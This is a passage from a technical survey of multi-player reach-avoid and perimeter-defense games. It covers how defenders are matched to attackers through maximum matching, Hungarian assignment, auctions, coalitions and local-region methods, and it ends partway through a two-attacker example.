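The best choice of pairs can be hard to see by eye. In the four-against-four example used by Chen and colleagues, the maximum matching sends defender 1 after attacker 1, defender 2 after attacker 4, defender 3 after attacker 2 and defender 4 after attacker 3. Sending defender 2 after attacker 1 also looks reasonable, but defender 1 would then have to take attacker 2, leaving defender 3 without an attacker it is sure to beat. A program can find the maximum matching by starting from any matching and repeatedly looking for a chain of swaps that makes room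 for one more pair. When no such chain exists, the matching is as large as possible. A rule that accepts pairs one by one and never revises them may end up with only half as many.

If the matching includes every attacker, it settles the game of kind, because the defenders cannot do better than stop everyone. A smaller matching gives only a lower bound on the number of attackers the defenders can stop, since two defenders may together stop an attacker that would beat either of them alone. Proving an equilibrium would also require a strategy that gets all the unmatched attackers through, which the one-on-one results don't provide.

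### Two ways to solve the pairs

Chen and colleagues first use their grid solution of the HJI equation, which takes half an hour to compute. If all defenders have the same speed and all attackers have the same speed, one solution covers every pair. If every player has a different speed, a four-against-four game may need 16 solutions, which would take about eight hours. A program can then check at any moment whether a defender can stop a given attacker by looking up the two players' positions in the stored solution.

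Their other method, path defence, is for defenders at least as fast as the attackers. The defender guards the shortest path between two points on the edge of the field, chosen so that the path separates the attacker from the target. It follows the attacker's shadow on the path, much as a cop does when guarding a shortest path on a graph, but only has to stay within the capture radius of the shadow.

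The defender must reach the path in time. Suppose it aims for a point $p$ on the path. The attacker threatens one end of the path once it is closer to that end than the capture disk of a defender standing at $p$ would be. Chen and colleagues prove that it is enough to check one entry point, the one for which the attacker would take equally long to threaten either end. If the players have equal speed, the defender can reach and hold the path exactly when it can get to this point within that time. The test requires only two-dimensional maps of travel times, instead of a four-dimensional calculation. The program repeats the test for many paths, and the defender wins if it can hold at least one path that shields the target.

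Path defence is conservative because the defender does not react to the attacker on the way to the entry point and must hold a whole path even when it could win by intercepting the attacker elsewhere. Its guarantee in the four-against-four example therefore covers only three of the four attackers.

With 937 paths, the program took about 60 seconds to compute the paths and another 30 seconds to find the defender positions that beat an attacker at a given place. With 30 paths, these times fell to 2.5 and 2.1 seconds, and the program still found more than 95% of the winning area. The computation time grows in proportion to the number of attackers, and giving defenders different speeds adds almost nothing to it. But the program has to repeat the second step whenever the attackers move, so the stored HJI solution is better suited to updates during play. On open ground with a straight border, the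 border formula directly gives the winner of each pair, so neither method is necessary.

### Matching again during play

The defenders can also recompute the matching at short intervals. The number of pairs never falls as long as every matched defender follows its winning strategy, because the old pairs all remain winning pairs. The number can rise when attackers play badly. Chen and colleagues simulated attackers that took the shortest obstacle-free route to the target, and updated the matching every 0.005 seconds. The matching had three pairs at the start and four after 0.4 seconds, so from then on the defenders were certain to stop all four attackers.

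*Multiplayer Homicidal Chauffeur Reach-Avoid Games* (2023) applies the same principle to players that move in different ways, and again the guaranteed number of captures never falls. *Pursuit Winning Strategies for Reach-Avoid Games with Polygonal Obstacles* (2024) reassigns defenders when a new allocation guarantees that they will stop more attackers.

Switching a defender to a different attacker can have drawbacks even when the guarantee still holds. Pandey and Muniraj (2026), in *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty*, point out that frequent reassignment wastes travel, while too much caution delays the response to an urgent threat. Defenders can also wait before choosing their attackers. In *Virtual Target Selection for a Multiple-Pursuer Multiple-Evader Scenario*, Weintraub, Von Moll and colleagues (2023) send pursuers to intermediate points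 first and let them choose their evaders there. An optimisation program places these points to keep travel and turning low. The evaders follow fixed courses that the pursuers know, so the plan carries no guarantee against evaders that react.

### Border defence with equal teams

A maximum matching maximizes only the number of attackers stopped. Garcia and colleagues solve a game of degree whose payoff is the sum of the attackers' distances from the border when they are caught. The defenders try to maximize this sum and the attackers try to minimize it. Each team has $N$ players, every defender is faster than every attacker, and the game uses point capture.

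Let $y_{ij}$ be the distance that the border formula gives for defender $i$ against attacker $j$. Suppose the defenders keep their first assignment for the whole game, as interceptor missiles might after locking on to their targets. The value is then

$$V=\max_{\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_{i\,\sigma(i)},$$

where $\sigma$ runs over the one-to-one assignments in which every distance is positive.

In the proof, once the assignment is fixed, each term of the payoff depends on a single pair, so the assignment's value is the sum of the one-on-one values $y_{ij}$. The defenders therefore start with the assignment that has the largest sum. Garcia and colleagues also check the HJI equation, in which the defender's and attacker's terms cancel within each pair.

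Where two assignments give the same sum, the value has a kink and the defenders need to agree on which assignment to use, for which a single message is enough. Elsewhere, each defender can work out the whole assignment itself if it knows all positions and speeds.

Ten defenders can be assigned to ten attackers in more than 3.6 million ways. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best assignment without trying them all, in a number of steps that grows roughly as $N^3$.

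### Two defenders against two attackers

Garcia and colleagues illustrate their solution with defenders at (−1.5, 4.2) and (9.3, 4.5), whose speeds are 1 and 1.04. The attackers start at (4.1, 11) and (5.5, 12.2), with speeds of 0.81 and 0.77. The border formula gives these distances:

| | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defender 1 | 3.225 | 3.745 |
| Defender 2 | 4.543 | 7.471 |

All four numbers are positive, so either pairing stops both attackers. Sending defender 1 after attacker 1 and defender 2 after attacker 2 gives 3.225 + 7.471 = 10.696. The other pairing gives only 3.745 + 4.543 = 8.288.

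The defenders would not find the better pairing if each considered only its own options. Both would choose attacker 1 if they went for the nearer attacker, and attacker 2 if they went for the larger capture distance. Subtracting 1 from both defenders' capture distances for attacker 2 separates their choices. Defender 1 then prefers attacker 1 (3.225 against 2.745), and defender 2 still prefers attacker 2 (6.471 against 4.543). The subtraction lowers the sum for every pairing by the same amount, and this pairing gives each defender its preferred attacker, so no pairing can have a larger sum. The Hungarian algorithm searches systematically for amounts to subtract that lead the defenders to different attackers.

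Under best play, defender 1 runs to the right and catches attacker 1 at (14.78, 3.22) after 16.3 time units. Defender 2 runs to the left and catches attacker 2 at (0.89, 7.47) after 8.6. Garcia and colleagues compare this with three games in which one team makes a mistake:

| Defenders | Attackers | Sum of distances |
|---|---|---|
| Better pairing, best courses | Best reply | 10.696 |
| Worse pairing, best courses for it | Best reply | 8.288 |
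| Better pairing, best courses | Courses suited to the worse pairing | 16.632 |
| Better pairing, pure pursuit | Best reply | Attacker 1 crosses |

Attackers that guess the wrong pairing do much worse, because attacker 1 then runs left, toward its actual pursuer. The last row shows that a good assignment does not make up for poor steering. If attacker 1 heads for (14.78, 3.22) and keeps going straight, it reaches the border after 23.1 time units, whereas pure pursuit would need 26.9 to catch it. Defender 2 still catches attacker 2, but closer to the border than under best play.

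The attackers can hold the payoff to 10.696 only if they know which defender is chasing each of them, and Garcia and colleagues include this pairing in the state of the game. If the attackers ran their best-play courses while the defenders secretly used the other pairing, the defenders could head straight for the meeting points and catch them at a total distance of about 17.7.

If the defenders may switch, 10.696 is only a lower bound, because they can guarantee it by keeping the first pairing and may be able to do better. After four time units of best play, the positions have changed so much that the other pairing has a value of 14.4. Attackers would therefore have to run differently from the start against defenders that can switch. Garcia and colleagues suggest that the attackers' best paths may be curved, but they have not found the value of this version of the game.

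### When the largest sum lets an attacker through

The assignment with the largest total distance does not always stop the most attackers. Suppose one assignment gives distances of 5 and −1 (a crossing) and the other gives 1 and 1. The first has the larger total, 4 against 2, but lets one attacker through, while the second stops both.

Defenders at (0, 0) and (11.2, 0) and attackers at (0, 7.5) and (3.9, 3.3) give almost exactly these numbers when α = 0.5. Only the first defender can stop the attacker nearer the border, but it could capture the other attacker much farther from the border.

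The theorem of Garcia and colleagues avoids this mistake by allowing only assignments in which every distance is positive. Their optimisation problem for the Hungarian algorithm leaves out this condition, so a program has to add it, for example by giving each losing pair a large penalty.

Vijay (2026), in *Geometric Coherence via Weighted Matching for 3D Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reach-Avoid Games*, prioritises the number of captures differently. The graph contains only winning pairs, and each pair's weight is its capture height plus a constant larger than the sum of all the heights. An extra capture therefore always outweighs any gain in height, and height only breaks ties between matchings of equal size. *Multiplayer Homicidal Chauffeur Reach-Avoid Games* had already used a distance term to break ties in this way.

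### Assignment without a central planner

The Hungarian algorithm needs all the pair values in one place. Defenders can instead find the assignment by bidding in an auction. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) notes that an auction works without access to the full table of values and tolerates interrupted communication, but does not guarantee an optimal assignment.

In the two-against-two example, both defenders bid for attacker 2. Defender 1 gains only 0.52 by getting attacker 2 instead of attacker 1, so it stops bidding at 0.52. Defender 2 would bid up to 2.93, so it wins attacker 2 and leaves attacker 1 for defender 1. This is the better pairing, and the winning bid serves as the fee. With many players, bids must rise by a minimum step to avoid deadlock, and the final assignment may be worse than the best one by up to that step times the number of defenders.

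*Distributed Attacker Assignment and Interception Control in Multi-Agent Target-Attacker-Defender Games* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two other methods from 2025. Soni and colleagues reassign defenders during play according to their distances from the attackers. Li and colleagues combine matching with a binary search in a distributed algorithm that minimises the time until the last capture. For a given time limit, one can keep only the pairs in which the defender would capture the attacker within the limit, and check whether a matching still includes every attacker. The search lowers the limit if it does and raises it if it doesn't, until it finds the shortest limit that works.

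Fan and colleagues divide a ring around the target into sectors, one for each defender. Each attacker adds a bell-shaped load centred on its bearing, and the boundary between two neighbouring sectors moves into the one with the larger load until all sectors have equal loads. With nine defenders and eight attackers, each sector ends up with eight ninths of one attacker's load. If the bells are narrow enough, two attackers in the same sector would exceed that load, so each defender gets at most one attacker.

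This guarantee requires the attackers' bearings to be far enough apart. Fan and colleagues limit how narrow the bells can be, because very narrow ones make the boundaries settle slowly. At that limit, the guarantee holds for nine defenders facing eight attackers only if the attackers are at least 8.3 degrees apart. The guarantee covers only the assignment, not whether a defender catches its attacker.

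In simulations with 10 to 50 defenders, each defender needed 0.3 to 0.5 milliseconds of computation, almost regardless of team size. The defenders still have to pass the attackers' bearings around the ring until every defender has all of them, which takes up to 25 relays for a team of 50.

Fan and colleagues report more interceptions with their method than with a central Hungarian assignment. However, the defenders using their method moved outwards before the attackers arrived, while those using the Hungarian assignment waited at the inner edge of the ring. Because the attackers were faster than the defenders, the early move may explain the difference.

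### Comparisons with nearest-target assignment

The simplest rule is to send each defender after the nearest attacker. In the two-against-two example, defenders that choose independently both go after attacker 1 and leave attacker 2 unopposed. If they instead match the closest pair first and then match the remaining players, they get the worse pairing, with a total of 8.288.

Such a rule may also need more coordination than its simplicity suggests. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses a version that recomputes the assignment at every step and assigns more than one defender to an attacker only when defenders outnumber attackers. This version requires either perfect communication or complete knowledge of the scene, so that each defender can work out what the others will do.

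Vijay compared three rules in 35 simulated scenarios, each with three defenders guarding a plane against ten attackers. Defenders could capture several attackers in succession, and under the two matching rules they could also form groups. Attackers with an assigned defender ran to the predicted capture point, and the rest ran straight for the plane.

| Rule | Total captures | Mean capture height |
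|---|---|---|
| Matching with height as tie-breaker | 137 | 5.36 |
| Nearest attacker | 135 | 5.53 |
| Matching by number alone | 112 | 3.87 |

The nearest-attacker rule did almost as well as the best matching rule, but it considered only attackers that the defender could beat alone, so it already used the solution of the one-on-one game. Compared with the best matching rule, it made about one more capture per run in one of the seven layouts and about one fewer in another. Its defenders also scored about four times as high on Vijay's measure of turning effort.

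Matching by number alone does poorly because several matchings can be equally large, and the method chooses between them using arbitrary details such as the order of the players in a list. When Vijay made unassigned attackers stand still, defenders using this method often wandered between separate groups of attackers. In three layouts designed to provoke this, the defenders ran out of time in 14 of 15 runs.

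Matching had a far larger advantage in *Collective search-and-capture under competing assignment policies* (Sepúlveda, 2026), which models 480 walkers looking for 480 motionless targets on a grid, where each walker can take one target. When walkers could be assigned targets up to five cells away, collecting every target took about 467 steps if the program assigned each target its nearest free walker, and about 445 if it accepted the closest pairs first. With a maximum matching recomputed at every step, it took about 33.

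Most of this gain came from the last few targets. Even under the nearest-walker rule, 90% of the targets were gone within ten steps. The matching also changed walkers' targets about 30 times as often as the simpler rules did. In this model, changing targets can waste time, but no target can escape in the meantime, so the result may not carry over to attackers running for a border.

*Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense* (Allen, 2026) tests assignment and steering together, using defenders that are faster than the intruders but cannot turn sharply. One baseline sends each defender to the nearest intruder, and the other also tries to put at least one defender on every intruder. In both, defenders steer towards their intruder's current position until the final approach. The game-theoretic tactics start from the second baseline's assignment, then repeatedly solve an approximate game that covers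 all defender-intruder pairs and can redirect a defender to a different intruder.

Against intruders that made evasive manoeuvres, the estimated chance of a successful defence rose from 94.6% with baseline tactics to 96.8% with the game-theoretic ones. Better steering may account for part of this gain. The simulated intruders did not react to the defenders' positions, so these figures do not measure how well either approach works against opponents that exploit its assignments.

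## Teams of defenders and changing assignments

One-to-one matching assigns no defender to an attacker that no single defender can stop. With α = 0.75, defenders on the border at (−3, 0) and (3, 0) can stop an attacker at (0, 3) only together. If there is also a second attacker at (0, 5), which either defender could stop alone, the maximum matching assigns one defender to the farther attacker and leaves the other defender unassigned, so the nearer attacker may cross. Yet the two defenders can stop both attackers if they change their assignments during play.

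### Matching attackers to coalitions

A first improvement is to match attackers to coalitions, groups of defenders that pursue one attacker together. Let $a_{sj}=1$ if coalition $s$ goes after attacker $j$, and $a_{sj}=0$ if it does not. A combination gets a variable only if coalition $s$ can stop attacker $j$ and no smaller part of $s$ can. The best assignment solves an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers:

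$$\max\sum_{s,j}a_{sj}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_s a_{sj}\le1\ \text{ for each attacker } j,\qquad \sum_{s\ni i}\sum_j a_{sj}\le1\ \text{ for each defender } i.$$

The first constraint sends at most one coalition after each attacker. The second puts each defender in at most one coalition.

With a third defender at (4, 0), the program guarantees that the team stops both attackers, while one-to-one matching still guarantees only one capture. The new defender can stop the farther attacker alone, so the original two can stop the nearer one together.

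Coalitions of one or two defenders are enough for a straight border, and coalitions of up to three are enough for a plane. Forty defenders can form 10,700 coalitions of up to three, so listing them is easy. But *Matching-Based Capture Strategies for 3D Heterogeneous Multiplayer Reach-Avoid Differential Games* proves that choosing among them is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would also provide one for many other problems that have no known polynomial-time algorithm.

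The proof starts from 3-dimensional matching, a problem known to be hard. The input is three lists of $m$ items each and a set of permitted triples, each with one item from every list. The question is whether some $m$ of the triples use every item exactly once. In the proof, the items on the first two lists are defenders, those on the third are attackers, and a permitted triple means that its two defenders can together stop its attacker. The defenders can then stop all $m$ attackers exactly when the matching problem has a solution.

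Limiting coalitions to two defenders does not make the problem easy, since this construction uses only pairs. But the proof relies on an arbitrary choice of which defenders can stop which attackers, without giving the players positions in space, so an efficient method may still exist for a particular geometry.

### A guaranteed fraction of the best assignment

The same paper proposes a shortcut, sequential matching. It first matches as many attackers as possible to single defenders. It then matches the remaining attackers to pairs of the remaining defenders, then to triples, and so on up to the largest coalition size $n$. According to Yan and colleagues, this takes polynomial time and yields at least $1/n$ as many captures as the best coalition assignment.

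The fraction follows from counting how many captures in the best assignment each choice can rule out. Matching a single defender to an attacker uses two players, so it can rule out at most two of those captures. Matching a pair of defenders to an attacker uses three players and can rule out at most three. Solving the last stage exactly loses no further captures. The best assignment therefore has at most twice as many captures as the one built in stages for $n=2$, and at most three times as many for $n=3$.

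The loss can reach one half. Suppose defenders 1 and 3 can each stop attacker A alone, while only defenders 1 and 2 together can stop attacker B. The first stage may send defender 1 after A, and then nobody can stop B. If it had sent defender 3 instead, defenders 1 and 2 could have stopped B as well.

However, the claim about running time has a gap. Choosing as many pairs as possible without using a defender twice is the same problem as in the hardness proof, so solving the second stage exactly is NP-hard. The paper uses a network-flow algorithm for this stage, which treats each pair as a separate unit. If defenders 1 and 2 can stop one attacker and defenders 2 and 3 can stop another, the algorithm may select both pairs even though defender 2 is in both.

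A simple local search does achieve the fraction in polynomial time for any fixed $n\ge2$. Start with any valid list of coalitions and their attackers. Add an entry whenever one fits, and replace one entry with two whenever possible. Let $M$ be the length of the list when no such change remains, and $B$ the length of the best list. Say that two entries clash if they share a player. Every entry of the best list clashes with at least one entry of the final list, and at most $M$ of them clash with only one, since otherwise another replacement would be possible. Each entry of the final list has at most $n+1$ players, so there are at most $(n+1)M$ clashes. Therefore

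$$2B-M\le(n+1)M,\qquad\text{so}\qquad M\ge\frac{2}{n+2}\,B.$$

This is half of the best number for pairs and two fifths for coalitions of up to three.

Either fraction describes what the defenders can guarantee at the start, and the outcome may be much better. *Matching-Based Capture Strategies* gives an example with eight defenders guarding a plane against nine attackers. Sequential matching first assigned seven defenders to four attackers. The defenders switched to a new matching only when it covered more attackers or after a capture. They later found a matching that covered six attackers, and eventually stopped eight of the nine.

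In one set of Vijay's simulations, where attackers stood still until defenders went after them, coalitions caught fewer attackers than solo defenders did but let none cross. Three defenders using coalition matching, with capture height as a tie-breaker, caught an average of 8.9 out of ten attackers and ran out of time with the other 1.1 still uncaught. Defenders that worked alone and always took the nearest attacker they could beat caught 9.4 and let the other 0.6 cross.

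### Spare defenders on a border

Even when one defender is enough to stop each attacker, a spare defender can help catch an attacker farther from the border. Garcia and colleagues extend their border game to teams with more defenders than attackers. The payoff is still the sum of the attackers' distances from the border at capture, and the defenders still commit to their first assignment.

When two defenders chase the same attacker, they again capture it at the lowest point of the overlap of its two Apollonius circles. If that point lies on only one circle, the other defender makes no difference. A third defender never raises the capture point, because at most two circles determine the lowest point of an overlap in the plane.

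In an example with α = 0.75, defenders start at (−3, 0), (3, 0) and (9, 0), and attackers start at (0, 4) and (6, 6). Alone, the left defender can catch the first attacker 0.57 units above the border, and the right defender can catch the second at a height of 2.21. If the middle defender joins the left one, the first capture height rises to 1.49 and the sum of the two heights is 3.70. If it joins the right one instead, the second height rises to 2.88, but the sum is only 3.45. Every other assignment gives a sum below 3, so the middle defender should help against the attacker nearer the border.

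Garcia and colleagues use the HJI equation to verify that the largest such sum is the value of the game. Their theorem makes the same assumptions about speed and capture as for equal teams, and applies only if some assignment stops all the attackers. They find the best assignment by listing and comparing the possibilities. There are about 7.5 million ways to assign twelve defenders in pairs to six attackers. The Hungarian algorithm doesn't apply directly, because the capture height for a pair is not the sum of a separate contribution from each defender.

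This solution does not cover the two defenders in the opening example. Whichever assignment they commit to, one attacker gets through.

### Local regions on a perimeter

*Cooperative Team Strategies for Multi-player Perimeter-Defense Games* (Shishika, Paulos and Kumar, 2019) studies a game in which defenders can change their assignments at any time. The defenders move along the perimeter of a convex target, and each can capture only one attacker. The payoff is the number of attackers that reach the target.

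The method begins with what the attackers can guarantee. Pick two defenders and follow the perimeter counterclockwise from one to the other. The local region of this stretch consists of the positions from which an attacker can reach the stretch whatever the two end defenders do. Defenders farther away can't help, because the end defenders would get there first. Only the inner defenders, who stand on the stretch between the two ends, can still interfere, and each of them can stop at most one attacker. If the local region contains $n_A$ attackers and the stretch has $n_D$ inner defenders, at least

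$$q=n_A-n_D$$

attackers get through.

For example, suppose α = 0.75, with defenders at (−3, 0), (0, 0) and (3, 0) on a straight piece of the perimeter and attackers at (−0.5, 1.5) and (0.5, 1.5). The middle defender can stop either attacker, but the outer two are too far away to stop either attacker, even together. The stretch between the outer defenders has a score of 2 − 1 = 1, so one attacker gets through although the defenders outnumber the attackers.

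The attackers can add up the positive scores of several local regions if the regions do not overlap. Let $Q$ be the largest such total. With $N$ defenders there are $N^2$ local regions, including those whose stretch runs all the way round from one defender back to itself. A program can find the regions that give this total in a number of steps that grows as $N^4$.

### Overlapping and implicit assignments

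The defenders also need a second count, $\hat q$, which is the number of attackers in a stretch's enlarged region minus the number of inner defenders. The enlarged region consists of the positions from which an attacker would beat either end defender acting alone. It contains the local region and the paired-defence region, where the two end defenders can stop an attacker only with a pincer move. If $q\le0$ but $\hat q=1$, the end defenders must begin a pincer at once. Otherwise an attacker could move from the paired-defence region into the local region and raise $q$ to 1.

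Shishika and colleagues turn this into an algorithm:

1. At the start, find $Q$ attackers whose removal brings the attackers' guaranteed total down to zero, and ignore them for the rest of the game.
2. Among the stretches with $\hat q=1$, take the one with the most inner defenders. Assign an attacker in its paired-defence region to its two end defenders. Leave this attacker out of the count and repeat until no stretch has a positive $\hat q$.
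3. Match the remaining attackers to single defenders. A pair from step 2 may count as one extra partner for an attacker that both of its members could stop alone.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 throughout the game.

The extra partner in step 3 is an implicit assignment that solves the opening example. The two defenders use a pincer move against the nearer attacker until one of them can stop it alone. At that point, either defender can still stop the farther attacker, wherever it has gone, so each defender takes one attacker. The coalition program cannot find this solution because it treats the pair as fully occupied. It counts one capture whether the pair pursues the nearer attacker or a single defender pursues the farther one, although only the first choice leads to two captures.

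Step 2 can also put one defender in two pairs. Suppose the defenders are at (−4, 0), (−3, 0) and (3, 0), and the attackers are at (0, 2.4) and (−0.5, 3.5). Stopping the first attacker takes the defenders at −3 and 3 together. Stopping the second takes either the defender at −3 alone or the defenders at −4 and 3 together. Both options use a defender needed to stop the first attacker, so a coalition assignment can guarantee only one capture.

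The algorithm gives the defender at 3 both jobs, one with each teammate. Both jobs require it to run left while its teammates run right, so it can do them at the same time. If the attackers run straight down, the defender that started at −4 can stop the second attacker alone after 1.22 time units. After 2.61 time units, either of the other two defenders can stop the first attacker alone.

In a simulated game with six defenders and five attackers, Shishika and colleagues used all these types of assignment together. Four defenders formed overlapping pairs against three attackers, a fifth defender chased the fourth attacker, and the last attacker had only an implicit assignment. From the same starting positions, the algorithm guaranteed five captures, compared with four for one-to-one matching.

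If pairs of defenders overlap in a chain, an implicit assignment can handle only one extra attacker, because the chain has one more defender than it has attackers. Each member of the outermost pair must be able to stop that extra attacker on its own.

### Why the two bounds meet

The attackers can guarantee $Q$ intrusions by running towards the stretches in their best selection. Shishika and colleagues show that the defenders can prevent any further intrusions, which completes the equilibrium. They first consider a game with $Q=0$ in which no stretch has $\hat q$ above 1.

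Every attacker gets an assignment in such a game. When step 2 ends, no enlarged region contains more attackers than inner defenders. By Hall's marriage theorem, step 3 can match all the remaining attackers unless some group of them has too few possible partners. Such a group would lie in an enlarged region with a positive $\hat q$, so step 2 would not have ended.

The assignments also never require a defender to run in both directions at once. Suppose a defender stood where two stretches meet and had to perform a pincer on each side. If the stretches have $l$ and $r$ inner defenders, their enlarged regions contain $l+1$ and $r+1$ attackers. The combined stretch has $l+r+1$ inner defenders, because the shared defender is one of them, and at least $l+r+2$ attackers. Its $\hat q$ is therefore also 1. Step 2 takes this longer stretch first and assigns one of the attackers to its end defenders,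 so one of the two shorter stretches no longer needs a pincer.

By the end of each pincer, one of the two defenders can stop the attacker alone. Shishika and colleagues prove that this change does not raise $q$ or $\hat q$ for any stretch. The number of pair assignments therefore falls until every attacker faces a separate defender who can stop it, and no attacker gets through.

If $Q$ is positive, the defenders must be able to reduce the game to this case by ignoring exactly $Q$ attackers. Suppose that removing any single attacker left $Q$ unchanged. Shishika and colleagues argue that the attackers would then have two equally good selections of regions with no attacker in common. Merging overlapping regions from the two selections would combine their attackers but count shared inner defenders only once, so the total would exceed the maximum. Removing some attacker therefore lowers $Q$ by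 one, and doing this $Q$ times brings it to zero.

The attackers can thus secure at least $Q$ intrusions and the defenders can hold them to at most $Q$, which makes the two team strategies a saddle-point equilibrium. The theorem requires all of the following:

- The target is convex, the defenders stay on its perimeter, and the attackers move freely outside it with simple motion.
- The defenders are at least as fast as the attackers (α ≤ 1), all members of a team have the same top speed, and capture means meeting exactly.
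- There are more defenders than attackers.
- Each defender can capture only one attacker.
- Every player knows all positions at all times.
- Once the defenders have set $Q$ attackers aside, no stretch starts with $\hat q$ above 1.

Shishika and colleagues justify the limit of one capture per defender by citing an earlier result that attackers can prevent a defender from making several. The last condition excludes, for example, starting positions where two of the remaining attackers are in the paired-defence region of the same two neighbouring defenders. From such positions, the attackers can still guarantee $Q$ intrusions, but the theorem does not establish that the defenders can prevent more.

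The perimeter defenders may switch assignments at any time, unlike the border defenders in the game of Garcia and colleagues. The equilibrium holds against every strategy the attackers could use.

### Forty defenders against 39 attackers

To measure how much cooperation helps, Shishika and colleagues compared $Q$ with the number of intrusions that one-to-one matching cannot rule out. They used 40 defenders and 39 attackers with equal speeds, and drew 10,000 random starts for each of several starting distances. In one version the defenders were evenly spaced, and in the other they stood at random points on the perimeter.

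The two numbers are similar when attackers start close to the perimeter, because almost every attacker gets in whatever the defenders do, and when they start far away, because single defenders can handle most of them. Cooperation matters most at distances in between. When the attackers started 0.1 units from the perimeter, the gap between the two numbers reached about 15 intrusions for the most extreme starting positions, while $Q$ was about 20, give or take 7. The average gap was smaller, but attackers that know the defenders use one-to-one matching could choose starting positions that produce a large gap.

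These figures are guaranteed bounds calculated from the starting positions, not results of simulated games. Defenders using one-to-one matching might let in fewer attackers than their bound if the attackers play badly. Shishika and colleagues do not report how many of the random starts satisfy the condition on $\hat q$, and for those that violate it, they prove only that the attackers can secure $Q$.

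In a separate test, the number of attackers varied from one upwards, and there was always one more defender than attackers. The exact coalition assignment often gave the same bound as the new method, but sometimes a worse one. It was also much slower, and its exhaustive search for the best coalitions failed to finish in some cases with 30 or more attackers. The time needed to choose which attackers to ignore grew roughly as the fifth power of the team size, so doubling the teams made this step take about 32 times as long, but the defenders need to do it only once. The time for the repeated assignments grew more slowly than the square of the team size.

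### Relaxing the conditions

Later results each relax one condition of the perimeter theorem, but mostly in games with fewer players. *Perimeter-defense Game between Aerial Defender and Ground Intruder* (2020) places the defender on a hemisphere over the target and proves that one defender and one attacker are in equilibrium when both head for the same point on the edge at full speed. Extending this result to teams would also require local regions and pincer moves for defenders that can fly over the target.

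Otte and Groß drop the requirement that defenders be at least as fast as the attackers. Their defenders on a cylinder change assignments by taking turns blocking a faster attacker, but the game has only one attacker.

*Multiplayer Reach-Avoid Differential Games with Defender-Side Information Delay* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the assumption of full information. It recalculates which defenders can stop which attackers when the defenders see everyone else's position late, then uses these results to assign defenders to attackers by maximum matching. In one example, a pair of defenders takes one attacker, a single defender takes another, and a third attacker gets through. The paper proves an equilibrium for one defender against one attacker, but the matching gives the team only a guarantee.

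Fan and colleagues also let assignments change during play. When an attacker leaves one defender's sector of the ring, its game with that defender ends and the defender of the next sector takes over. Their equilibrium applies to each of these one-on-one games, where the payoff combines distances and effort. They do not show that the whole team stops as many attackers as possible.

Yan and colleagues list the interaction between separate pursuits as an open problem. Coalition assignment treats each pursuit as a separate game, although all players share the same space. Defenders on different assignments may collide, but a move against one attacker can also put a defender in a better position against another. The perimeter method uses this second effect through its implicit and overlapping assignments. It relies on a perimeter defender having only two directions to run, so that any two assignments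 require either the same direction or opposite ones. A defender on open ground can choose any heading, and the best headings for two assignments will rarely be the same.

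## Attackers that outnumber the defenders or keep arriving

If each defender can make only one capture, four defenders can stop at most four attackers, however they are assigned. Interceptor missiles have this limit, but a robot or patrol boat may be able to pursue another attacker after catching the first, so a single defender may stop a whole team. Its chances depend on where and when it makes each capture, and the attackers can influence both.

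### Two evaders in succession

Breakwell and Hagedorn studied a game of this kind without a target, in which a fast pursuer tries to capture two slower evaders one after the other in the least total time. Garcia and colleagues cite later work that extends the game to more evaders.

Suppose the pursuer starts at $P$ with speed 1 and has committed to catching the evader at $E_1$ before the one at $E_2$. If it makes the first capture at a point $X$, the other evader does best to run directly away from $X$ from the very beginning. At the first capture, that evader is $\|X-E_2\|+\alpha\|X-P\|$ away, and the pursuer then gains on it at the rate $1-\alpha$. The whole chase lasts

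$$T=\|X-P\|+\frac{\|X-E_2\|+\alpha\|X-P\|}{1-\alpha}=\frac{\|X-P\|+\|X-E_2\|}{1-\alpha}.$$

The evader at $E_1$ can choose any point $X$ on its Apollonius circle, so it picks the one whose distances to $P$ and $E_2$ have the largest sum. Wherever this point is unique, the formula satisfies the HJI equation for this order of capture, with an added term for the passing time.

In an example with α = 0.5, the pursuer starts at (0, 0) and the evaders start at (3, 0) and (0, 6). If the nearer evader runs directly away from the pursuer, the pursuer catches it after 6 time units and the whole chase lasts 29.0. If it instead runs to (5.72, −1.02), partly away from its teammate, the pursuer catches it slightly sooner, after 5.81 time units, but the whole chase lasts longer, at 29.7.

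### Luring the defender away

In a game with a target, this kind of sacrifice can decide who wins. *Cooperative strategies for two-evader-one-pursuer reach-avoid differential games* (Yan, Shi and Zhong, 2021) analyses two attackers approaching a straight border guarded by one faster defender. The attackers know which of them the defender is chasing, and the defender can see their current headings. The solution divides the starting positions by whether the defender can catch both attackers, one or neither.

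Suppose the defender starts at $D$ and chases attacker A before attacker B, which starts at $B$. If the first capture takes a time δ and leaves the defender at $C$, then B can reach a point $X$ before the defender when

$$\|X-B\|<\alpha\,(\|X-C\|+\delta).$$

Yan and colleagues call the boundary of this region a δ-Apollonius circle, although it is a circle only when δ = 0. The condition has the same form as the one for a capture radius but with the opposite sign, so lost time enlarges the attacker's region, whereas a capture radius shrinks it.

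When the defender runs straight to $C$, the lost time is $\delta=\|C-D\|$. B therefore gets through if, for some border point $X$,

$$\frac{\|X-B\|}{\alpha}<\|D-C\|+\|C-X\|.$$

The right-hand side is the length of the defender's detour to $X$ through $C$. Even if attacker A cannot cross, it can choose $C$ within its own Apollonius circle to make this detour as long as possible.

The positions-only rule of Dorothy and colleagues limits how far A can draw the defender, but its limit on how long the chase lasts is loose, which is a problem because B keeps running in the meantime. A defender that can see A's heading can use parallel pursuit to limit both the distance and the time.

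While A keeps a straight course, parallel pursuit leads the defender straight to a meeting point $I$, and A's circle shrinks towards $I$ in proportion to the distance left. After a fraction $f$ of the run, each point of the smaller circle is $fI+(1-f)C$ for some point $C$ of the original circle. By the triangle inequality, the time already used plus the remaining route through that point to $X$ is at most $f$ times the detour through $I$ plus $1-f$ times the detour through $C$. This total cannot exceed the longest detour available at the start, so A gains nothing by changing course later. So for this order of capture, the defender can stop both attackers exactly when A's circle stays clear of the border and no detour through it is long enough to let B cross.

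### Which attacker to chase first

Suppose the defender is four times as fast as the attackers (α = 0.25) and starts at (0, 0), on the border. Attacker A starts at (0, 5) and attacker B at (6, 3.5). The defender could easily catch either attacker if it came alone.

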